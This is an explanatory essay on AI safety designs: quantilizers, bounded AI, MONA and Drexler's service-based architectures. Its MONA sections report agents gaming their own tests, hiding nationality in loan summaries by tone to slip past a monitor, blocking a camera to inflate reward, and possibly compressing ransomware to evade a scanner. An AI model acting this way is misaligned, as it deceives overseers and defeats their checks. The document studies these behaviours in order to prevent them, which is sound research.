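No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a method gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q, the guarantee would fail if all the harm came from that action. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the best, until the probabilities sum to 1.

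The bound is also an answer to Armstrong's objection. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to reach a threshold, but not to pick at random from the better ordinary actions. If people would build one with probability one in a billion, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 builds one with probability at most one in 100 million.

### Choosing q and the base distribution

Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) examines when this guarantee is worth having. He splits the true value of an action into a part U that the designers wrote down and a part I that they left out. If the omitted part can only be harmful, and k is its average harm under the base distribution, then the quantilizer's true value is on average at least

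(average of U in the top fraction q) − k/q.

Suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average over the top fraction q is 1 − q/2, and let k be 0.005. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. With q = 0.1, the guarantee rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. With q = 0.01, it falls back to 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, because the extra selection adds little to U but multiplies the possible harm by ten. As q approaches 0, the guarantee falls without limit.

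Quantilizing loses its advantage under other assumptions. If the hidden harm can never exceed some known amount, designers may do better by letting the component take the best action and accepting that loss. If hidden effects can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only imitation has any guarantee. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. Imitating ordinary actions would then average zero, but a quantilizer whose top tenth came entirely from the bad half would lose 1,000 with every action. Carey thinks the second assumption fits fully general, autonomous tasks, where an ordinary action can have large and complicated consequences much later. He considers it an open question whether any important tasks suit a quantilizer.

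The usefulness of the bound also depends on the base distribution. If 5% of ordinary actions do harm, the bound for q = 0.1 is 50%, which is too high to offer much protection. The distribution also needs variety, because a very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from.

### Components that act many times

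The bound applies to one choice, but an architecture may use the same component thousands of times. Repetition does little to weaken the bound if each use can cause harm only by itself. A thousand ordinary actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, carry a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises that to at most 1 in 100, the same tenfold limit as for a single choice.

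The bound is much weaker when harm requires several actions together. Suppose a disaster requires a particular choice at each of three steps, and each choice has a 1 in 100 probability under the base distribution. All three together have a probability of one in a million. A component that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can raise each probability to 1 in 10, so the bound for all three is only 1 in 1,000. In general, quantilizing n steps separately multiplies the ordinary risk by up to (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, six steps raise the bound on a one-in-a-million risk to 1, which provides no guarantee.

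In an extreme example from Taylor, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its ordinary behaviour is a coin toss. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. With q = 0.5, either choice could become certain at every step, so the step-by-step bound cannot exclude a sequence that encodes a dangerous AI system. Taylor doesn't expect a quantilizer to produce that sequence, but she uses the example to show that designers can't assume the harms of separate actions add up.

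Quantilizing the whole sequence as a single choice could restore the original bound, but it gives up some performance. Suppose a component chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, its utility is their sum, and every pair is equally likely under the base distribution. If it quantilizes each number separately with q = 1/8, both are at least 0.875 and the average sum is 1.875, but the expected harm can be as much as 64 times the ordinary level. If it chooses from the best eighth of all pairs, the expected harm can be at most 8 times the ordinary level, but the average sum falls to about 1.67. Choosing the whole sequence at the start is also hardly practical for a component that works every day for a year.

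Alternatively, the designers could make each step less selective. Keeping the total increase in risk to a factor of ten would require a q of about 0.46 at each step over three steps, and about 0.98 over a hundred. At 0.98, the component would discard only the worst 2% of ordinary actions each time and would be little better than an imitator. The same arithmetic applies when several quantilized components pass work to one another, even if they don't collude. Quantilizing therefore seems best suited to occasional, self-contained decisions. Short-horizon training deals with harmful multi-step plans more directly, by removing the reward for them.

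### Evidence from language models

LessWrong's entry on *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and Carey wrote in 2019 that the idea mainly needed experiments. Few experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 come close to testing it. The nearest ones concern best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the user gets the one rated highest by a program trained to predict answer quality. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its probability in a single sample. Best-of-N therefore satisfies Taylor's bound with N in place of 1/q.

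*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) had a small language model write 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. An established scoring program stood in for true quality, and the experimenters trained imperfect scorers on its judgements. Where reward hacking appeared, true quality peaked at a certain N and then declined as selection became stronger. This matches Carey's formula, where a moderate q does better than a very small one. But the "true" quality was itself a program's output, and a drop in answer quality is much less serious than the disasters Taylor had in mind.

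*Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested something closer to a quantilizer on models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. The system spread its choice over several high scorers among 75 candidates instead of always taking the best one. The better settings raised safe task completion by about 8 to 9 percentage points over the 43.8% the model achieved without selection. Spreading the choice very widely lost most of that gain. No setting was best for every measure and every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the method as "a modest mitigation". *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries a different remedy for best-of-$N$ by scoring candidates pessimistically.

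*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to a language model, steering it to maximise one objective while others, such as harmlessness, need only reach a threshold. The model therefore still pursues one objective without limit. The paper leaves for future work the question that matters most here, which is whether satisficing reduces the harm from optimising a flawed reward too far.

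### Limiting abilities instead of effort

*Bounded AI might be viable* proposes restricting a component's abilities, whereas all of these methods restrict only how it chooses. Mateusz wrote the post in early 2025 at Convergence Analysis, a research group, as a fallback in case nobody slows AI development or learns to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe. He describes a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are capable enough to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but lack the combination of abilities that would make them catastrophic. Such a system would be very good at some things and deliberately poor at others.

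One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It needs to understand the literature, design chemical searches and run tests on cells. It must not be good at persuading people or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. A person or a non-AI program checks every experiment before it starts, and the search favours drugs similar to those researchers have already tested, much as a quantilizer favours ordinary actions.

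Mateusz asks designers to specify how large the system's effects could be and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its area of work. The less certain designers are about the size of the effects, the more they need people to be able to interrupt them easily. He also distinguishes a model's abilities from those of the whole system. A model that is harmless alone may become more capable once developers connect it to tools, so testing each component separately is not enough.

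Mateusz's evidence that an AI can have some abilities without others includes AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and poses no threat of taking control of anything. He also mentions OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level questions but not play tic-tac-toe perfectly. AlphaFold is the better example because its designers built it for one task. The gaps in o1 were accidents of training, and Mateusz says it isn't clear how long such gaps will last. Separating abilities also looks difficult in some of his cases. For example, he wants a programming assistant that writes excellent software but cannot deliberately insert a hidden weakness, although both require much the same knowledge.

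A commenter asked how this differed from corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Mateusz replied that his systems would not be powerful enough to need full corrigibility. The commenter also objected that the plan seems to assume nobody will build anything stronger. They argued that a world sensible enough to stop there would not be rushing ahead, and that persuading the leading companies would not be enough because many developers would eventually be able to build dangerous systems. Mateusz answered that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on what kinds of AI are already in wide use, and that changing this might be possible, though not easy.

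The reader thought bounded systems should instead aim at a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops others from building dangerous AI, and Mateusz partly agreed. But a pivotal act would require great ability in at least one area. The reader doubted that anyone currently knows how to build a system that reasons very well in a narrow field but can't reason about general problems, such as how to take over the world.

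## Short-sighted training guided by far-sighted approval

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is designed to prevent the harmful multi-step plans that quantilizers handle badly. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the method, which trains an agent to choose each action as though nothing after it counted. The agent still has to do useful work over many steps, so an overseer, which can be a person or a system, rates how much each action seems to help with the rest of the task. This rating is the approval reward. The idea goes back to Christiano's approval-directed agents, and MONA turns it into a training method that developers can test.

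### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This stops working once an agent finds strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a win counts however surprising the strategy. When a reward only approximates what people want, overseers may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or exploits a mistake in the reward.

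A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that earns a high reward, such as a chatbot's flattering answer. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, which work only together. For example, an accounting agent might remove a category of expenses from the list that an auditor checks, then file a false claim in that category a week later.

Multi-step hacks are often harder to catch than single-step ones. There are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can weaken the checks on later ones, and a long sequence can lead into situations that no human has seen before. MONA is meant to leave overseers with only single-step hacks to find.

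### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state sᵢ looks for the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where γ is again the discount factor and E is the average over what might happen next. MONA replaces this with

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward from the environment, which is often zero until the task is finished. The second, rᴬ, is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. Only this second term trains the agent to act with foresight.

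Suppose an agent writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. The overseer rates the tests, giving 0.8 for easy ones and 0.9 for thorough ones. The second reward depends on how many of the agent's tests the program passes, and it is 1.0 if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests (0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8) over thorough ones (0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5). MONA compares only the ratings of the tests, 0.8 and 0.9, so it favours thorough ones. The overseer gives the same ratings under both methods and doesn't need to know that writing easy tests is the first step of a cheat.

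MONA requires few changes to standard training. Developers let the agent work through whole tasks as usual, then split each record into one-step episodes and run an ordinary training algorithm on them. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies already works in much the same way. MONA makes the most difference for agents with long tasks, where developers would otherwise add up reward over the whole task.

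### What the theorem says

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about what they call control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more of what it is trained to maximise by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward what the agent is trained to maximise.

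In ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward. All those rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for an action count when choosing it, so the agent has an incentive to influence those two rewards and the next state, but no incentive to influence later states or rewards.

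The proof takes only a few lines once the diagrams are drawn, so the theorem's usefulness depends on how accurately the diagram represents the agent's situation. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a poor action look promising. The result also assumes that approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If it did, the diagram would need an arrow from a later state to the approval, and the agent would again have an incentive to control that state.

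Farquhar and colleagues also explain why they couldn't prove that short-sighted training rules out multi-step hacks. An agent may take the first step of such a hack by accident because that step earns a high immediate reward. They construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, the maximum, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Looking further ahead can therefore reduce the total reward, and a short-sighted agent can still follow a plan that pays off later. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than planned ones, since a long strategy that looks good but is bad is hard to find without searching for it.

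### Writing tests for one's own code

The first experiment resembles the example above. Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, as the agent. They used 1,149 simple programming problems and kept 500 of them for evaluation. The agent read a problem and wrote ten tests for it. A second, fixed copy of the model gave each test 1 point if it was valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 if it was neither. The agent then wrote a program and earned the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program, which further increased an ordinary agent's incentive to write easy tests.

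The model was already good at such problems, so the experimenters told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it tried and learned. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

Ordinary training produced the hack. After about 500 training steps, an agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it often repeated one trivial test and wrote a program that always gave the same answer. MONA agents wrote more varied tests and real solutions. The ordinary agents earned more training reward, but their programs did worse on good tests they had never seen. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

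In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked MONA co-author David Lindner why MONA agents didn't write trivial tests too. A trivial test can be correct, so a judge scoring only correctness should give it full marks. Lindner thought the main reason was that the model judging the tests also favoured thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considered the judge's bias realistic, because a human who couldn't fully evaluate the tests would still find ten identical ones odd.

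MONA removes the extra reward for starting a hack, but it doesn't penalise the first step. If that step earned as much approval as an honest one, the model's existing tendencies would determine which it took. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the hack, but does need to prefer the honest action at least slightly.

MONA also left a single-step hack available. An agent could write thorough tests and then a program that listed the expected answer to each. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, more often with ordinary training, and that the length penalty was meant to discourage it. This supports the claim that single-step hacks are easier to fix, although the penalty worked only because the designers knew what kind of program to discourage.

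### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash assessed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. Another copy of the model read each summary and imposed a penalty of up to 1 for any reference to nationality. The reward for the decision was 1 if it matched the recorded answer and -1 otherwise.

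Farquhar and colleagues made the recorded answers unfair on purpose. All Welsh applicants were to be accepted and all English ones rejected, while the applicant's income and expenses pointed to the recorded answer in only 70% of cases. An agent that ignored nationality and judged by income and expenses could therefore earn at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

on average. A higher score meant that information about nationality was getting through.

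Over five runs of each method, ordinary agents scored above this limit and MONA agents roughly reached it. Both kinds of agent almost entirely avoided the penalty, which averaged less than 0.002. To find out what caused the decisions, the experimenters changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the recorded answer the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

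The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent's summary described her debts as very low compared with her income when she was listed as Welsh, but warned that she had very little money left over when she was listed as English. This is steganography, the hiding of a message in text that looks innocent. Farquhar and colleagues knew of no earlier case of it arising from standard reinforcement learning of a language model agent.

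They later found that the monitor was probably not the cause. In one run they had accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so the agent received extra reward for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still produced much the same hidden signals. They suspect the model was already unlikely to mention nationality, so tone was an easier way to pass on the information. The comparison with MONA is still valid, but the experiment is weak evidence that penalties from a monitor teach a model to hide information.

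To test whether the hack really took two coordinated steps, the experimenters gave the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and let it make the decisions. If an agent scores 0.4 using its own summaries and the untrained model scores 0.2 using the same ones, half of the agent's score depends on its own decision-making. For MONA agents this share was about 50%, since they wrote neutral summaries and learned separately how to decide. For ordinary agents the share started low and gradually rose to a similar level. They seem to have first written summaries that would sway any reader, which is a single-step hack, and later learned a code that they could read better than the untrained model.

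### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a small grid instead of a language model so that the experimenters could vary the horizon. An agent on a 4×4 board earned 1 for every box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 at each step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box falling in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other in, and then push in the first. If the intended solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 16, the agent earns 0.94 for the intended solution and 1.84 for the hack.

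Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best action for every position exactly instead of training a neural network. They based approval on how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position under a corrected reward, which penalised pushing in the second box. With this approval and a horizon of one step, an agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew longer, agents increasingly learned to block the camera.

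The experimenters then added random errors to the approval to simulate an overseer with poorer foresight. The one-step agent solved the task less reliably, and restoring good performance required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough to solve the task but too short for the hack. Agents trained without approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents trained with very inaccurate approval.

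In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. This suggests that developers could safely use somewhat longer horizons when even the simplest hack is complicated, but outside a toy world nobody knows in advance how complicated that hack is.

The method also worked with neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact rates for the original neural-network runs, using data the original team released. Agents with ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath reran the exact calculation on the grid but did not independently replicate these rates.

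In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behaviour about as quickly as it taught the intended behaviour from scratch. Because the network was already hacking, the change had to come from the rewards, and not merely from steering the network away from trying the hack.

An experiment on collusion was inconclusive. Two language model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the experimenters expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to coordinate, including opening bids of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much they could afford, but they settled on bidding up to their limits, just as MONA agents did. The published experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether MONA prevents collusion between components.

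### Approval must not come from the outcome

MONA depends on how the overseer determines approval. A natural way to make ratings more accurate would be to let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and use its performance as the approval for the first step. The agent in training could no longer coordinate with its future self, because the fixed copy would take the later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment, and the hack returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use nationality without being told to. Changing the nationality in the applications again changed the decisions. Each agent was still looking only one step ahead, but its reward for that step now included the outcome of the next one. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and never on what the action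 led to.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the kinds of approval roughly from safest to least safe. The most cautious overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer personally had to finish the task. This is restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for starting anything the overseer couldn't complete. A less cautious overseer estimates how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what the agent would do. They expect this to often be the right choice, and they treat the ratings in their main experiments as this kind of approval.

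Beyond this point, the risk grows. An overseer might ask a prediction market, where people bet on results, how well the loan agent will score after writing a given summary. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing the reason for their prediction. Simulating the rest of the task makes approval depend more directly on the outcome. If the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and bases approval on the rewards, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

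Heath tested a kind of approval that an automated overseer might provide. In the camera world, Heath trained one simple program to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

These were small pilots, mostly with a single run per setting. The best one lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. The test also gave the overseer information that MONA is supposed to do without, since a program can learn to recognise hacking only if someone has already labelled examples of it. It remains unclear whether an overseer trained on ordinary judgements could guide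 a MONA agent well.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that short-sighted training does not provide the protection its supporters expect. Even an overseer who never sees an action's outcome has to imagine it to judge whether the action will help, and he reasoned that the overseer can be misled by imagined outcomes as well as by real ones.

Filan put this argument to Lindner with Ngo's example of an AI system that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The system plans a book full of propaganda in favour of AI. Its overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines how the book will continue, and likes the result. Imagining the propaganda may have persuaded the overseer, or the overseer may expect the book to sell and not recognise it as propaganda. Either way, the approval rewards the first step of the plan.

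The objection also has a mathematical form. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and give an ordinary agent the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next state).

If the agent takes the most approved action at every later step, each subtracted term cancels the approval at the next step, and the total reward is M(s, a). Taking a less approved action later can only lower this total. Ordinary training with reward R therefore favours the same actions as short-sighted training with approval M. A short horizon can't make incentives safe by itself, because a long-horizon agent could have the same incentives. The protection must come from how overseers produce approval, or from limits on an agent's ability to corrupt it.

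Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval exactly equals the future reward that the best possible agent would collect, MONA produces an agent that is optimal for the original reward. They present this as evidence that short-sighted training needn't limit performance. But if the original reward is flawed, the optimal agent is the one that hacks it. In the camera world, perfect approval based on the reward the agents actually received would have favoured blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by calculating approval from the corrected reward.

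Lindner accepted that the best strategy under MONA could include a multi-step hack, but replied that training is much less likely to find it. Training changes a model gradually by reinforcing what it happens to try, and the first step of a hack will usually look strange or pointless to the overseer. In his view, Ngo's argument assumes a model that already makes long-term plans against its overseer, and MONA is meant to avoid creating such a model.

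Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story in which no such model is needed. An AI system makes chemicals and happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. Its overseer imagines taking the chemical, foresees feeling pleased with the system, and so approves the work now. Training then pushes the system towards making stronger versions of the chemical. Lindner could not rule this out, and described it as a case where the future outcome leaks into the approval.

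They largely agreed that the danger arises when overseers can predict a result that looks good without seeing how the agent will bring it about. If overseers don't foresee the high reward, they won't approve the first step because of it, and if they foresee both the reward and the bad way of getting it, they will refuse. Lindner found it hard to think of cases where a person could predict the result but not the method, apart from delegating to something like a prediction market. Filan suggested that an agent might set up a company or write another program, which the overseer could correctly expect to meet its target without knowing how. Lindner recognised this as a key problem in choosing the approval signal and said that the team had no general solution.

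Filan's example seems the more worrying one for an architecture with many components, because people regularly approve work by contractors and software whose methods they can't follow. Lindner's reply is strongest when the overseer can understand each step, as with the summaries and tests in the main experiments. The loan experiment with the fixed model shows how quickly the protection disappears once a good result counts as a reason for approval.

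### How much performance the method gives up

Like Christiano's Arthur, a MONA agent will miss good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's famous move would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA. They accept this limitation because training can't keep only the good incomprehensible strategies if the overseer can't tell them from the bad ones.

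The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose an expert can accurately say how well they would do after each possible action if they finished the task themselves. An agent that always takes the action with the highest such value, counting any immediate reward, will earn at least as much on average as the expert. For example, a chess player who can judge positions better than they can find moves could train a program to examine every legal move and choose the one leading to the position the player rates highest. The guarantee requires accurate values and applies to measured reward, which may itself be flawed.

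Lindner is optimistic about research because he often recognises that a student's proposal is excellent, even though he would never have thought of it himself. He told Filan that MONA probably couldn't match the best ordinary training might achieve with a well-specified reward, but he hoped it could still produce systems well above human level that were good enough to automate much of the work on AI safety.

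Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that AlphaGo's move is a good example of what MONA would lose. Lee Sedol didn't dismiss the move, and commentators began to understand it fairly soon. People understand other discoveries by Go programs, especially in the opening, only after playing out about ten more moves, in a game of around 200. An overseer who could look ahead that far might approve many of them. Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how much stronger than the amateur it could become. This would measure how much performance MONA loses much better than the published experiments, in which the ordinary agents' apparent advantage came largely from reward hacking.

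Developers can also give up some safety for performance by lengthening the horizon. The agent then counts the immediate rewards of the next few steps and receives approval for the position it reaches at the end. Unlike a discount factor between 0 and 1, this gives no weight to rewards beyond the horizon. But the steps within the horizon affect each other, and Farquhar and colleagues say the results are hard to predict.

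The length of a single step matters just as much. If one step is writing and running an entire program, MONA doesn't prevent a hack contained in that program. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well short of what an agent would need to do something unacceptable, and short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. For a strongly superhuman agent, a step might have to be very short, and they don't know how short.

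### When to use it

Training with MONA doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may have acquired a character that leads it to pursue multi-step hacks even when they aren't rewarded. Single-step hacks need other remedies, such as better tools to help people judge what they see. The researchers therefore think MONA may be necessary for very capable systems but is never sufficient.

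In 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it on the systems of the time. Those systems were weak enough, and their uses low-risk enough, that developers could expect to notice and correct most reward hacking. The researchers recommended better monitoring first, but expected this advice to change as agents became more capable, especially if models became able to copy themselves to other computers or resist correction.

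Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for safety properties so important that developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures. For example, an agent that earns money on the internet might discover that it can send ransomware, and a scanner might catch the malicious code. If developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner catches the code, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress it so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn the trick if compressing the code didn't improve its approval. They advise developers who use a monitor's judgement as part of the reward to avoid training over the full length of a task, unless the developers will accept reasoning that the monitor can't read.

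## Large tasks done by many limited services

MONA shortens an agent's horizon but leaves one agent to do the whole task. Another approach divides the task among many components, each with a small job and no goal involving the final result. Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes scheming more likely, even if the training episodes are short. Developers could avoid such training if many limited components could carry out long projects together.

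### Tools that only display their answers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for this in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. A reader reposted that part of his critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from a tool, because it isn't instructed to maximise anything through what it displays. He thought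 this made a tool different from an oracle, which he understood as an agent locked in a box.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it must decide how to think and what to learn. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software works without goals. A reader of the repost noted a problem with the first step, in which the tool scores an action by predicting what would follow. The tool could predict what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if it displays the action as its answer. In the second case, the display's effect on the user counts toward the score, so the tool has much the same problem as an oracle rewarded for self-fulfilling forecasts. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues separately, on economic grounds, that agents will outcompete tools.

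### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an economy of AI tools, which he calls comprehensive AI services, rather than the single tool Karnofsky described. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A service in his sense is a bounded task that a system performs on request, with limited resources and in limited time.

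Drexler's main example is translation, where he limits the system's task but not its knowledge. The task ends once the system has translated the text it was given. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry helps it translate, and its knowledge might one day far exceed any person's. But if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it should use its computing power only for translating.

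He also rejects the common assumption that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. He argues that optimising for a bounded task removes whatever doesn't help with it, so well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is persuasive for activities that use a lot of computing power, but less so for a harmful tendency that uses almost none until a rare opportunity arises, because developers seeking efficiency have little reason to remove it.

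Some services build other services. If a hospital wants a system to read a new kind of scan, one service collects the doctors' requirements, another generates possible designs, and others train and test the system. People decide whether to use it, and another service monitors its performance. The finished scan reader doesn't need the ability to build AI systems.

Drexler uses this idea to answer the argument that rapid AI progress requires an agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of human tasks, and people can automate more of them as AI advances. Progress can therefore speed up across the whole research process without any one system improving itself. He accepts that this could lead to superintelligent services.

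His case against needing a general agent has three steps:

- No single service requires every possible skill.
- To meet new demands, people need a way to develop new skills.
- Services that develop other services provide this, so the collection as a whole can become fully general.

A general agent would need all the same functions, but would combine them in one system that is harder to inspect. Drexler concludes that such an agent offers no compelling extra value. He says the "C" in his term "Comprehensive AI Services" is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). Coordinating the other services is itself a service, so anyone who claims that an agent could do more must either have misunderstood the model or doubt that it is feasible.

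By definition, a collection that includes every useful service and coordinates them perfectly will match any agent, which settles part of the dispute. It is an empirical question whether developers can build such a collection as cheaply as an agent, and whether it would lose much performance when components pass work to each other.

Drexler argues that real work divides naturally into separate tasks. Medical research, for example, consists of many different jobs, such as modelling cells, designing experiments and comparing proposals for funding, and the law already requires human oversight of experiments on people. In his version, no component ever receives the task "cure cancer". He is responding to a warning, which he quotes, that a superintelligent system given that task might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He also expects leaders to keep control of strategic decisions.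 Missile defence may require decisions too fast for people, but long-term strategy seldom does, and a system that could make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options to leaders instead.

Developers could limit each component without understanding its inner workings by controlling what information it receives, how large it is, how long it remembers information and whether it can change. They could also ask several systems for competing proposals and have other systems look for faults in those proposals.

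Drexler doesn't claim that the result would be safe by default. Criminals could use the services, companies could use them to make products more addictive, and anyone with access could order a dangerous agent. He thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone prevents it, though by then the world would already have powerful services for defence. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that interacting services might begin to behave like an agent nobody intended to build.

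### Separate roles for one plan

Drexler's later post *The Open Agency Model* applies these ideas to large projects. "Agency" here means an organisation, such as a government agency, and "open" means that people can see its plans. Some models propose plans and others criticise them. People use the criticism to choose a plan, and most proposals are discarded. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps.

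Suppose a town wants a bridge that will last a hundred years. The work could go through these roles:

- **Setting the goal.** One component asks the council about traffic, boats and money, then turns the answers into a specification with two lanes, eight metres of clearance and a budget of £40 million.
- **Proposing.** Several models each draw up dozens of designs.
- **Evaluating.** One component simulates floods, another estimates a century of repairs, and a third earns its reward only by finding faults. None of them knows which model produced which design.
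- **Choosing.** The council sees a shortlist with the costs, the risks and the points on which the critics disagreed. It votes, and human engineers check the winning design.
- **Executing.** Separate components order steel, schedule crews and track spending, each with its own budget and end date.
- **Monitoring.** Another component compares the bridge with the predictions. If a foundation sinks by 30 millimetres where the design allowed 10, work stops and the planning models receive a new request.

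Drexler's 2019 report sketches similar stages for engineering design, from a conversation with the client to a cycle of generating, simulating and scoring candidate designs. The hundred-year requirement appears in the specification and the simulations, but no component needs the goal of keeping the bridge standing that long. Each component's task ends when it delivers its output, such as a drawing from a proposing model or a report from a critic.

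As with MONA, the foresight comes from outside the component that acts, so the town must be careful about how it rewards the components. Suppose design X is worth 8 to the town and has a 50% chance of winning the vote, while design Y is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. If developers reward a proposing model for the value the town actually receives, its expected reward is 0.5 × 8 = 4 for proposing X and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for proposing Y. This favours Y, and the model could raise its expected reward further by making its proposals more persuasive. Drexler proposes judging each option by its expected results if the client adopts it. X then scores 8 and Y scores 6, and persuasiveness doesn't raise either score. He admits that competition between suppliers may still favour systems that tell clients what they like to hear.

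Readers of Drexler's post questioned how much the arrangement adds. One pointed out that developers can also give a single agent a budget and a deadline and require it to write down its plans. The same reader warned that an organisation of well-behaved parts can still drift toward goals nobody wants, as companies of good people sometimes do.

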